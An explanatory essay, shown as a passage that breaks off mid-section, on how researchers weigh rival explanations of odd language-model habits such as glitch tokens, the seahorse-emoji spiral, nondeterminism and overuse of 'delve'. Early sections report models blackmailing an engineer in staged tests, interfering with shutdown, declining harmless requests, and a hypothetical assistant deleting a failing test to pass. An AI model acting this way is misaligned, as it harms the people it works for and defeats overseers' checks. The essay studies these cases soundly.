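# How Researchers Decide Between Competing Explanations of Odd Behavior in Language Models

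## What does it take to explain an odd habit in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into assistants, which have habits that nobody designed. They overuse certain phrases, flatter users, decline harmless requests and, in some tests, interfere with attempts to shut them down. Each habit has popular explanations, most of which spread before anyone ran an experiment. A good explanation identifies a cause well enough to predict when the habit will appear and what would stop it. Engineers build an assistant in stages, and any stage can introduce a habit, so the search for a cause starts with how the assistant was built.

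### How an assistant is made

A language model reads text as tokens and writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes tokens as short chunks, often only a few characters long, that can be common words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it.

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I wrote a", after which a model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". The model's behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which start out random. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability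 of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably behave like an assistant. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to specific, practical applications. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant.

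Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this is still next-token prediction, but on pairs of prompts and responses. The model can pick up turns of phrase as well as content from the person or model that wrote the responses. Developers then collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or a model. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic generates some of its response rankings synthetically, guided by a "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave.

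In the classic method, developers fit a reward model to the preference data so that it can score new answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring ones. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, a fixed rule can replace the reward model. The method affects where researchers look for the cause of an odd habit. If an assistant overuses a stock phrase, a reward model may have scored the phrase too highly, but under direct preference optimization only the preference pairs can be at fault. A rule that checks sums doesn't score wording, though training can still reinforce whatever wording happens to accompany correct sums.

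The stages are less separate than this outline suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on another 100 billion, deliberately including instruction data and worked reasoning. A habit in the Olmo 3 base model could therefore come from assistant-style text.

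The length of a training stage is also not much of a guide to its influence. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shapes models more than instruction tuning does, because it makes up most of training. That may hold for abilities, but a study from Anthropic is a counterexample for conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) cut a model's rate of misbehavior in staged ethical dilemmas from 22% to about 1%. They did this by training it on conversations in which the assistant advises a user on a hard moral choice. The conversations totaled roughly three million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

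### Three kinds of "why"

Someone who asks why a model does something may want to know which part of training produced the habit, or which computation produces it each time it occurs. If the habit is an action, they may also want to know what the model was trying to do. They can make that question testable by asking which outcome the model's actions would keep serving if the circumstances changed.

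Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a failing test from a project, and its developers establish that reinforcement learning had rewarded runs in which every test passed. That finding about training would not identify the computation that leads to the deletion. It also would not show whether the assistant was removing evidence of failure or clearing away a file it had classed as clutter. To find out which, the developers could rerun the task with the same test passing and see whether the assistant still deletes it.

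Kutasov and colleagues investigated what in training had led Anthropic's Claude 4 models to sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios. They began with three candidate causes. First, training meant to shape the model's conduct might have rewarded such behavior by accident. Second, the behavior might have carried over from some other part of post-training. Third, safety training might have left a gap. It consisted overwhelmingly of chat and had no examples of a model using tools on its own, so a model doing that might fall back on expectations about AI from pretraining, including those from science fiction.

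They favor the gap. Their strongest evidence is that misbehavior went down during reinforcement learning, both in the models they had tried to improve and in the baseline, which would be surprising if the rewards had been teaching blackmail. They also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This result is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because good examples might reduce blackmail whatever had produced it. A third test bears on what happens when the model runs, though like the other two it doesn't identify the computation involved. Misbehavior was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the idea that the model was continuing a story about some other AI, although the rate under the name Claude was still high.

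Researchers can misinterpret a model's computation even when they can observe it directly. Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which assigns numerical weights to parts of the input, and researchers often assumed that the largest weights marked the words that mattered most to a decision. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, tested this by altering the weights in trained text classifiers and checking whether the decisions changed. Attention was a noisy guide to importance, and rankings based on gradients (how sharply the output responds to a small change) often predicted the effects of the alterations better.

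### Three folk theories

A folk theory is an untested explanation that spreads because it sounds right. Three come up often.

Token-level hedging is the theory that a model picks a phrase because the phrase postpones or softens a risky choice of the next word. People have used it to explain the "It's not X, it's Y" construction, among other habits. If the theory is right, the phrase should appear more often where the model's probabilities are spread over many continuations, and less often where one continuation is clearly best.

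Myopia is the theory that a model behaves oddly because it computes only the next token and does not prepare later ones. It predicts that the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, will show no sign of it preparing words several tokens ahead. It also predicts that the model will have trouble wherever an early word creates a requirement that only a later word can meet.

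According to the data artifact theory, a model has an odd habit because of something unusual in its training text or in how developers processed that text. If the theory is right, researchers should find the unusual feature when they search the data, other models trained on the same data should have the same habit, and a model trained without that feature should not have it.

The data artifact theory can be true alongside hedging or myopia, because it is about training and they are about the computation the model runs now. For example, a model could have learned a stock phrase from its data and also produce it mainly where the next word is uncertain. Myopia is plausible largely because pretraining scores predictions one token at a time, and McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed planning failures in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to this. But training scored this way may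 still favor a computation that prepares for later tokens, if the preparation improves the predictions. Researchers have to examine the computation itself to find out whether a model is myopic.

Influence from the data is easier to test, and McCoy and colleagues did so by giving models pairs of tasks that were equally complex but not equally common in Internet text. One task was to decode a simple cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the decoding rule was the same. On Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42% with the most common variant and 23% with a rare one. Today's models may do far better on such puzzles, but the comparison was sound because it varied probability while keeping difficulty the same. It shows an effect on accuracy, but doesn't establish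 whether a habit of style has the same origin.

The prediction that removing an oddity from the data will remove the habit can also mislead. Serrano found that certain words in training sets were correlated with certain labels and reweighted the data to remove the correlation. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed much of the original bias. She attributes this to the reweighting's adverse effects on more complex patterns in the data. So a habit may still come from the data even if it persists after researchers remove its apparent source, and a defender of the data artifact theory can nearly always point to a subtler pattern that nobody removed.

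### Why the evidence is usually thin

Several explanations of an odd habit can fit the available evidence equally well, a general problem that philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose an assistant turns nearly every answer into a bulleted list. Its pretraining text may have been full of lists, or the example answers it was trained on may have been. The people comparing answers may have preferred lists, or the reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference of theirs. Each of these would lead to the same transcripts, so collecting more transcripts would not show which explanation is right.

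Access to the training data and the rewards would help explain an odd habit, but outsiders have neither for most leading models. Ettinger and colleagues show how this can mislead researchers. They write that the leading public work on reinforcement learning with rule-checked answers started from models whose makers had not revealed the pretraining or midtraining data. If those data already contain the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones do, and an experimenter will credit reinforcement learning with an improvement that an earlier stage of training had made possible.

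The Olmo 3 team is an exception, having released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also accompanies a release with checkpoints from every major training stage. A researcher can measure a habit in each checkpoint and see where it increases sharply. The increase shows where the habit surfaced, but an earlier stage may have contributed to it. The Olmo 3 models are also fairly small, at 7 and 32 billion weights, so applying a finding to a commercial assistant requires an assumption that outsiders cannot check.

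Outside researchers also can't repeat a test once a company withdraws the model version it was run on. McCoy and colleagues ran their GPT-4 examples on one date-stamped version and warned that others might give different answers. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the Claude models it has deployed, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. This lets the company study those models later, but it doesn't by itself give anyone else access.

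Once a behavior is known, people can easily make up explanations for it. So can the model, which will fluently explain its own behavior when asked. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that the model may be uncertain whether its introspective reports match what actually happens inside it. An assistant's account of why it chose a phrase is also generated text, and researchers need to check it like any other hypothesis.

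### Rival hypotheses and how to weigh them

The standard advice on this problem appears in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, an 1889 lecture by the geologist Chamberlin. It describes how an investigator who has thought of an explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child. The explanation is "still lovingly tentative", but the investigator notices the facts that fit it and neglects the ones that don't. Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation at the same time, so that no single one becomes the favorite.

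He saw a further benefit in recognizing that several causes may act together, which matters a good deal for language models. His example was the basins of the Great Lakes. There was good evidence that they had once been river valleys, that ice had dug them deeper and that the earth's crust had sagged beneath them. Each theory had supporters and was partly right, so the task was to measure how much each cause had contributed.

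*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) turned Chamberlin's idea into a routine. Researchers list the alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt also proposed asking of any theory, "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" To show what happens when nobody asks this, he told a possibly apocryphal story about a chemistry professor who explained to his class why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that the table listed it as shorter, the professor replied that this was easy to understand too, and gave a different reason. People often explain language models in the same way, citing a model's caution to explain a vague phrase one day and an emphatic one the next.

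*Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, a later assessment of Platt's method, describes its wide influence, from ecology to psychology, and the severe criticism it drew for idealizing a few fields. For explaining odd habits in language models, the method's main weakness is its assumption that only one branch of the tree survives. When causes combine, as in Chamberlin's lakes, an experiment that shows that one is at work does not rule out the others.

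It also helps to replace "ruled out" with a number. Take two theories, A and B, and some result. The rule for updating is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result if A is true})}{P(\text{result if B is true})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the result had a 90% chance under both A and B, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the result is. The habit itself usually doesn't change the odds either, because people devised both theories to explain it. If the result had an 80% chance under A and a 10% chance under B, the ratio is 8. Someone who began with even odds should then favor A by 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Someone who began by thinking B was four times as likely as A should end up favoring A by 2 to 1. A test with a ratio far from 1 is called a discriminating experiment.

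Three weak clues that each favor A by 2 to 1 also give a total of 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2), but only if they are independent. Suppose A is the theory that reward training produces a certain phrase, and the clues are that three companies' assistants all use it more than their base models do. If all three companies took their example answers from one older assistant that often used the phrase, that shared source is a confound, something that varies along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result. Once the first assistant shows the increase, the other two will probably show it under either theory. If the chance of each further increase is then 90% under A and 75% under B, each of those clues has a ratio of only 1.2, and the total is 2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or just under 3 to 1. If the later clues merely repeat the first, the total stays at 2 to 1.

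The percentages are often guesses, and guesses made after seeing the result tend to favor the theory the researcher already prefers, so it is best to write them down beforehand. The ratio compares only the theories on the list. A result that favors A over B by 8 to 1 gives no support to A over a theory C that makes the result just as likely as A does.

### A case from earlier machine learning

Machine learning researchers faced the same problem with a technique called batch normalization, well before chat assistants were in common use. The main experiment from that episode is still a good example to follow. A neural network passes data through a series of layers. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) added a step that rescales a layer's inputs, over each small batch of training examples, to an average of zero and a variance of one. The network can then learn to stretch and shift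 the values again. With this change, one leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed a reason why their technique worked. As training changes the early layers, the distribution of inputs to the later layers keeps shifting, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. The two researchers called this "internal covariate shift" and held that their technique reduced it. The explanation was intuitive and became the accepted one.

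Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained image classifiers with batch normalization and added random noise right after the normalizing step, changing the noise's distribution at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than those in a network without normalization. If the benefit came from stability, the noise should have removed the benefit. Yet the noisy networks trained almost as well as the normalized ones and much better than the ordinary ones. The same amount of noise stopped an ordinary network from training, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

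The original definition was loose, so a defender could still reply that the shift means something other than a change in averages and variances. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that such a vague idea is hard to falsify. To address that reply, Santurkar and colleagues tried a second definition, based on how much a layer's own training signal changes when the layers before it are updated. By that measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than those without it.

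*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) proposed a different explanation, supported by measurements and a mathematical argument. It held that batch normalization makes the training problem smoother, so the effect of a small step in a promising direction predicts the effect of a larger one. A year later, *PyHessian* (2019) reported that the smoothing held for deeper networks but not necessarily for shallow ones. In one shallow network, removing batch normalization led training to a flatter solution, the opposite of what people expected. The 2018 experiment had seriously weakened the old theory but had not shown that the new one was true in general. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original explanation does not seem to be valid, but says it deserves no more criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims that appear in the field every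 year.

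## Does the oddity come from the model or from the software around it?

Several layers of software sit between a user and a language model. These include the tokenizer, a server that processes each request together with other people's, and code that picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also add instructions and control how much of a conversation the model sees. A fault in any of these layers can look like a trait of the model, so researchers should rule out a bug before explaining an odd answer by what the model believes or intends.

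### Glitch tokens

In 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that certain strings, the best known being "SolidGoldMagikarp", made OpenAI's models behave bizarrely. When asked to repeat one of these strings, a model might dodge the request or make something up. The explanation turned out to be much more mundane than the avoidance this behavior suggests.

A typical tokenizer builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with very short pieces and repeatedly merges neighboring pairs that often occur together, adding each merged pair as a new entry, until the vocabulary is full. If a username appears often enough in the sample, the whole name becomes a single token. Developers then train the model, often on different text. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts when the token appears. If the training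 text hardly contains the username, training barely adjusts its embedding. When a user types the name, the tokenizer still converts it into that one token, and the model has to continue from an embedding that carries almost no information about the name.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this account to predict that neglected tokens should be recognizable from the model's weights alone. Most models keep separate embeddings for reading and for writing tokens. Training usually includes a step that shrinks weights toward zero, and if a token never appears in the input, no other update offsets that shrinkage in its reading embedding. An unusually short reading embedding therefore suggests that the token was neglected in training.

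Models that use one set of embeddings for both jobs need a different sign. Training keeps lowering the probability of tokens that don't come next, so the embeddings of tokens that never come next all drift the same way. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens they knew to be unused, which gave a reference vector $u$. For every other token, with embedding $e$, they computed

$$1 - \frac{e \cdot u}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

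This is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a token with a value near zero is suspect. They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each vocabulary. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

Land and Bartolo's best check used OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they could get counts of how often each token had appeared in training. The warning signs tracked those counts closely. They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and the model failed on 191. Of those, 175 were among the 993 suspects, whereas a random sample of 993 tokens would have caught about four.

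Comparisons between models suggest that the strings alone don't cause the problem. GPT-J and Phi-2 use the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but were trained on different text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in both of them but not in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo confirmed only ten such tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had more than 170. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of OpenAI's closed models, but candidates from open models with the same tokenizer also caused problems in those older than GPT-4o.

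Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have glitch tokens too. In January 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to a survey of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the token " Nameeee" could be mistaken for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite user reports of the problem in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In ten open models they classed 12% to 20% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1%. The difference doesn't show that the problem has grown, because Tang and colleagues count any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or give the length of, and a model can miscount the letters of a familiar word.

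Their more useful result comes from an intervention in which they left the model's weights unchanged and gave it the same text, cut into different tokens. In one example, a model asked about "fort awesome" described an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, it described a game about building forts. Cutting "fortawesome" into ordinary tokens restored the relevant answer. Across the ten models, recutting repaired 85% of the glitch tokens, and 82% of those that had failed the plain repetition test.

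Since neither the text nor the weights changed, the way the text was cut must have mattered in those cases. But this doesn't show that 85% of the tokens were neglected in training, because the researchers' program searched for the best cut for each token, and simply undoing the tokenizer's last merge repaired only about 40%. A finer cut may also make spelling easier for reasons unrelated to neglect. And not every oddity in a vocabulary comes from too little training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes clusters of ethically concerning tokens in a small Qwen model and infers that the training text contained too many of them.

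### The missing seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, has no seahorse emoji. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT kept answering that there was one. It would produce a fish or horse emoji, say it was wrong, try again and get stuck. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* quotes one such answer: "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all."

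One explanation is that the model falsely believes a seahorse emoji exists. In a passage in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, the AI researcher Theia Vogel suggests that the model may have copied this belief from the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji, or inferred it from the many other sea animals that have emojis. Such a guess is reasonable enough, since someone did formally propose a seahorse emoji, though the proposal was rejected in 2018.

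A second account, which *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits to Brian Huang, concerns the output. To produce an emoji, a model has to build up activations that resemble the vector for that emoji's token or tokens. For a seahorse, it combines something like "seahorse" with something like "emoji", but no token matches the result. A third account, in Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, concerns the spiral. Once a tropical fish has appeared, the most likely continuation is a correction, because people so often write a statement and then correct it. This account is plausible, but no experiment supports it.

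Vogel looked inside models with the "logit lens", which takes the activations from an intermediate layer and converts them into token probabilities as if the computation ended there. According to Spicker's (2026) summary of the findings in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, the models had assembled a combination in their late layers that worked like "seahorse + emoji". The final step then selected the nearest emoji that exists, which differed from model to model. These readings support the second account, at least as a description of how the models come to output the wrong emoji, but they don't show that the combination drives the output. To show that, someone would have to alter the combination and see whether a different emoji appears.

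Spicker goes further and argues that the model's knowledge is correct and only the output channel fails, so more facts in training would not help. That can't be right as it stands, because the belief that the emoji exists is itself a factual error. Also, some models don't spiral, even though none has a seahorse emoji to output. Gemini and Meta AI answered heise online's question without spiraling, although they had information about a blog post on the phenomenon and may have looked it up. In one release of SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, an anonymous test from September 2025, all three listed models, including Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max, scored zero for delusion.

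A model can't produce a seahorse emoji because Unicode doesn't include one. Blaming the model's vocabulary is slightly misleading, since many tokenizers can represent a rare character byte by byte, which lets a model produce an emoji that has no token of its own.

The two main accounts are therefore compatible. The false belief explains why a model says yes, and the missing character explains why it then outputs a fish. Saying yes before finding the emoji also looks like a failure to look ahead, but that is a separate question. The model itself contributes more to the oddity here than in the other three cases, and the explanation is the least secure of the four.

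### Different answers at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but it often doesn't, and a user could easily conclude that the model is undecided.

Engineers had a better explanation, but it was also wrong in an important respect. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Graphics chips (GPUs) do many additions in parallel, and the usual explanation is that the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

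In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that parallel arithmetic alone doesn't explain the variation. If it did, repeating the same calculation on the same chip should sometimes give different results. The post includes a short program that multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results are identical to the last bit. The results of some GPU operations do depend on which part finishes first, but a language model doesn't normally use those operations when it generates text.

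The lab traced the variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server would produce exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests. But users can't tell how busy the server is, so the changes look random to them.

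To measure the effect, the lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

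The chip was still working in parallel, so under the usual explanation the rewrite should have made little difference. This made the experiment a good way to distinguish between the explanations. The deterministic version was slower even after some tuning, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. The usual explanation was partly right, since rounding is necessary, but people had misidentified what changes the order of operations.

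LMSYS accepted the diagnosis and built the fix into SGLang, another program for running models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses also change with the number and version of the GPUs, not only with batch size. In reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer.

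This matters for nearly every experiment on model behavior. If a researcher changes one word in a prompt and the answer changes, the cause may be the new word, or it may be that the server was busier the second time. The researcher can't tell which by running each prompt once, even at temperature zero.

### When Claude got worse

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately degrading the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs.

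The first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

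The second bug, from August 25, was a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in an English answer. The third bug appeared when new code for selecting tokens exposed a fault in the software that translates programs for TPUs. That fault could drop the most probable token from the candidates. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

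Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may hardly move, and partly because the results were already noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. When complaints spiked on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a routine traffic change. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the matter as resolved on September 17.

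Anthropic was investigating itself, and outsiders cannot check what it intended. Still, the details fit bugs much better than a secret switch to a cheaper model, which would not easily explain Thai characters in English text. Users were right that quality had fallen, and any who noticed that it varied were right too. The postmortem is less conclusive about which models the third bug affected. Engineers confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where they undid the change as a precaution.

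Much the same thing happened again in the spring of 2026, when users said for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Willison (2026) commented that the complaints were about real problems, but that the models had not caused them.

One of the changes shows how a software fault can look like a mental trait. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep discarding reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had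 been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally.

Another change came from a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model. From April 16, the line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in final responses unless the task required more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction.

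The remaining change was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting, so it knowingly gave up some quality for speed. Anthropic told users about the change and let them reverse it, but those who suspected a decision rather than an accident were partly right. It restored the old default on April 7.

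### Fixes and predictions

Three of these cases could be settled because someone could change one component, leave the model's weights alone and see the oddity disappear. That is strong evidence, but a fix can work for reasons its makers don't understand. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. The following August, they corrected what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed the third bug of that summer, which the workaround had been hiding.

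Predicting new cases helps guard against this. Land and Bartolo used their account of glitch tokens to find bad tokens in models nobody had yet complained about, which a patch for "SolidGoldMagikarp" alone could not have done. The batch-size explanation implies that servers without GPUs also give varying answers, which nobody would expect if GPU parallelism were the cause.

Researchers could test the seahorse explanation in a similar way. If a false belief starts the spiral, models should also spiral over other missing emojis that people commonly misremember, but not over ones that nobody thinks exist. Telling a model beforehand that there is no seahorse emoji should also stop the spiral. The causes of habits such as overused words are harder to establish, because they may lie in the training data, and nobody can replace part of a finished training run the way an engineer replaces a tokenizer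 or undoes a server change.

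## Are overused words copied from the training data or rewarded into the model?

A model could overuse a word because the word was common in its training text, or because a later stage of training rewarded answers that contained it. If the model copied the habit, it should use the word about as often as its training text does, and the base model should already have the habit. If rewards caused it, the habit should appear or grow during post-training, and the people or programs that score answers should tend to prefer answers that contain the word. Supervised fine-tuning makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because the example answers may come from an older model that learned its habits from rewards.

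The best-known cases are the word "delve", ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and the em dash. Researchers have made the most progress explaining the goblins, mainly because the investigators worked at the company that trained the model.

### The spread of "delve"

By early 2024, readers had noticed a sudden increase in "delve" and a handful of other words in scientific abstracts. To identify the overused words, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) took 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and compared how often each word appeared in 2020 and in 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common. Starting with the largest increase, the researchers discarded words such as "omicron" that world events or scientific advances could explain, until they had 50 words with no obvious explanation.

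"Mash" had become ten times as common with no clear explanation, but ChatGPT isn't known for overusing it. To find which words ChatGPT does overuse, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. These "focal words" include "intricate", "underscores", "realm" and four forms of "delve". In PubMed, "delves" had gone from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. People may have written some of the text behind that increase themselves. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research that found similar words becoming more common in conversational podcasts, perhaps because people had picked them up from AI text.

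None of this explains why ChatGPT overuses certain words. Juzek and Ward listed possible sources, including the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the tokenizer, the request for scientific style, and human feedback, then tried to rule some out. This argument by elimination succeeds only if the true cause is on the list and every rejection is sound.

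Juzek and Ward first checked whether the words could have come from the training text. OpenAI doesn't publish that text, so they counted the focal words in four large collections that might resemble it: PubMed abstracts, arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia, and a collection made up mostly of news. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, while the highest rate in any of the four was 3.2. Juzek and Ward concluded that ChatGPT's rates were far higher than those in all the collections. Their counts support this for most of the words, but "boasts" was more common in the news collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were more common in arXiv abstracts. Copying is still a reasonable explanation for those four words.

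Word overuse also differed greatly between models. When GPT-4o mini wrote abstracts from the same summaries, "delves" fell to 23 per million and "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. English text in general can't have changed that much between two models from the same company. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, or that its raters may have reacted to the overuse, but they can't rule out that their method caused the difference.

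One popular theory at the time was that the overused words came from the raters' dialect. Companies had hired many of their raters in African countries, and "delve" was supposedly common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward checked samples from many countries in the International Corpus of English and found no variety of English in which the overused words they were studying were especially frequent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the samples contain only about a million words, and "delves" occurs between 0.3 and 3 times per million words in larger collections. A sample that size might contain the word once or not at all, so the search could easily miss a variety that used it twice as often. The corpus also records what people write, and raters may like a word in an answer without using it themselves.

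To test the architecture, the researchers used Meta's Llama models, which come in base and chat versions with the same design. They ran the human and ChatGPT abstracts through both versions and measured per-word entropy. They interpret lower entropy as meaning that a text is less surprising to the model.

| Model | Abstracts by | Base version | Chat version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Humans | 1.616 | 1.051 | 0.565 |
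| Llama 2 | ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3 | Humans | 1.862 | 1.174 | 0.688 |
| Llama 3 | ChatGPT | 1.928 | 1.165 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 | Humans | 1.854 | 1.731 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 | ChatGPT | 1.838 | 1.653 | 0.185 |

In all three generations, the chat version predicts both kinds of text better than the base version does, and the improvement is larger for ChatGPT's abstracts. Something in post-training therefore brings Llama closer to ChatGPT's way of writing, and architecture is probably not the main cause. But the comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and human feedback, because the chat versions have had both. It also can't isolate the effect of the focal words, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in tone and sentence structure too, and a chat model may also be better at predicting those.

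Finally, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three focal words and one with none. If human feedback had taught ChatGPT these words, raters should have preferred the abstracts that contained them. They slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was well within chance. In half of the pairs, the abstract with focal words had "delve" in its first sentence, and raters preferred the other abstract by a statistically significant margin. In the remaining pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstract with focal words, again within chance. Some participants had probably learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT, which would make them a poor stand-in for people who rated answers before the overuse was known. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to include the focal words, and an abstract is worse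 when it has to use a word like "surpasses" that doesn't fit the paper.

### A second test of human feedback

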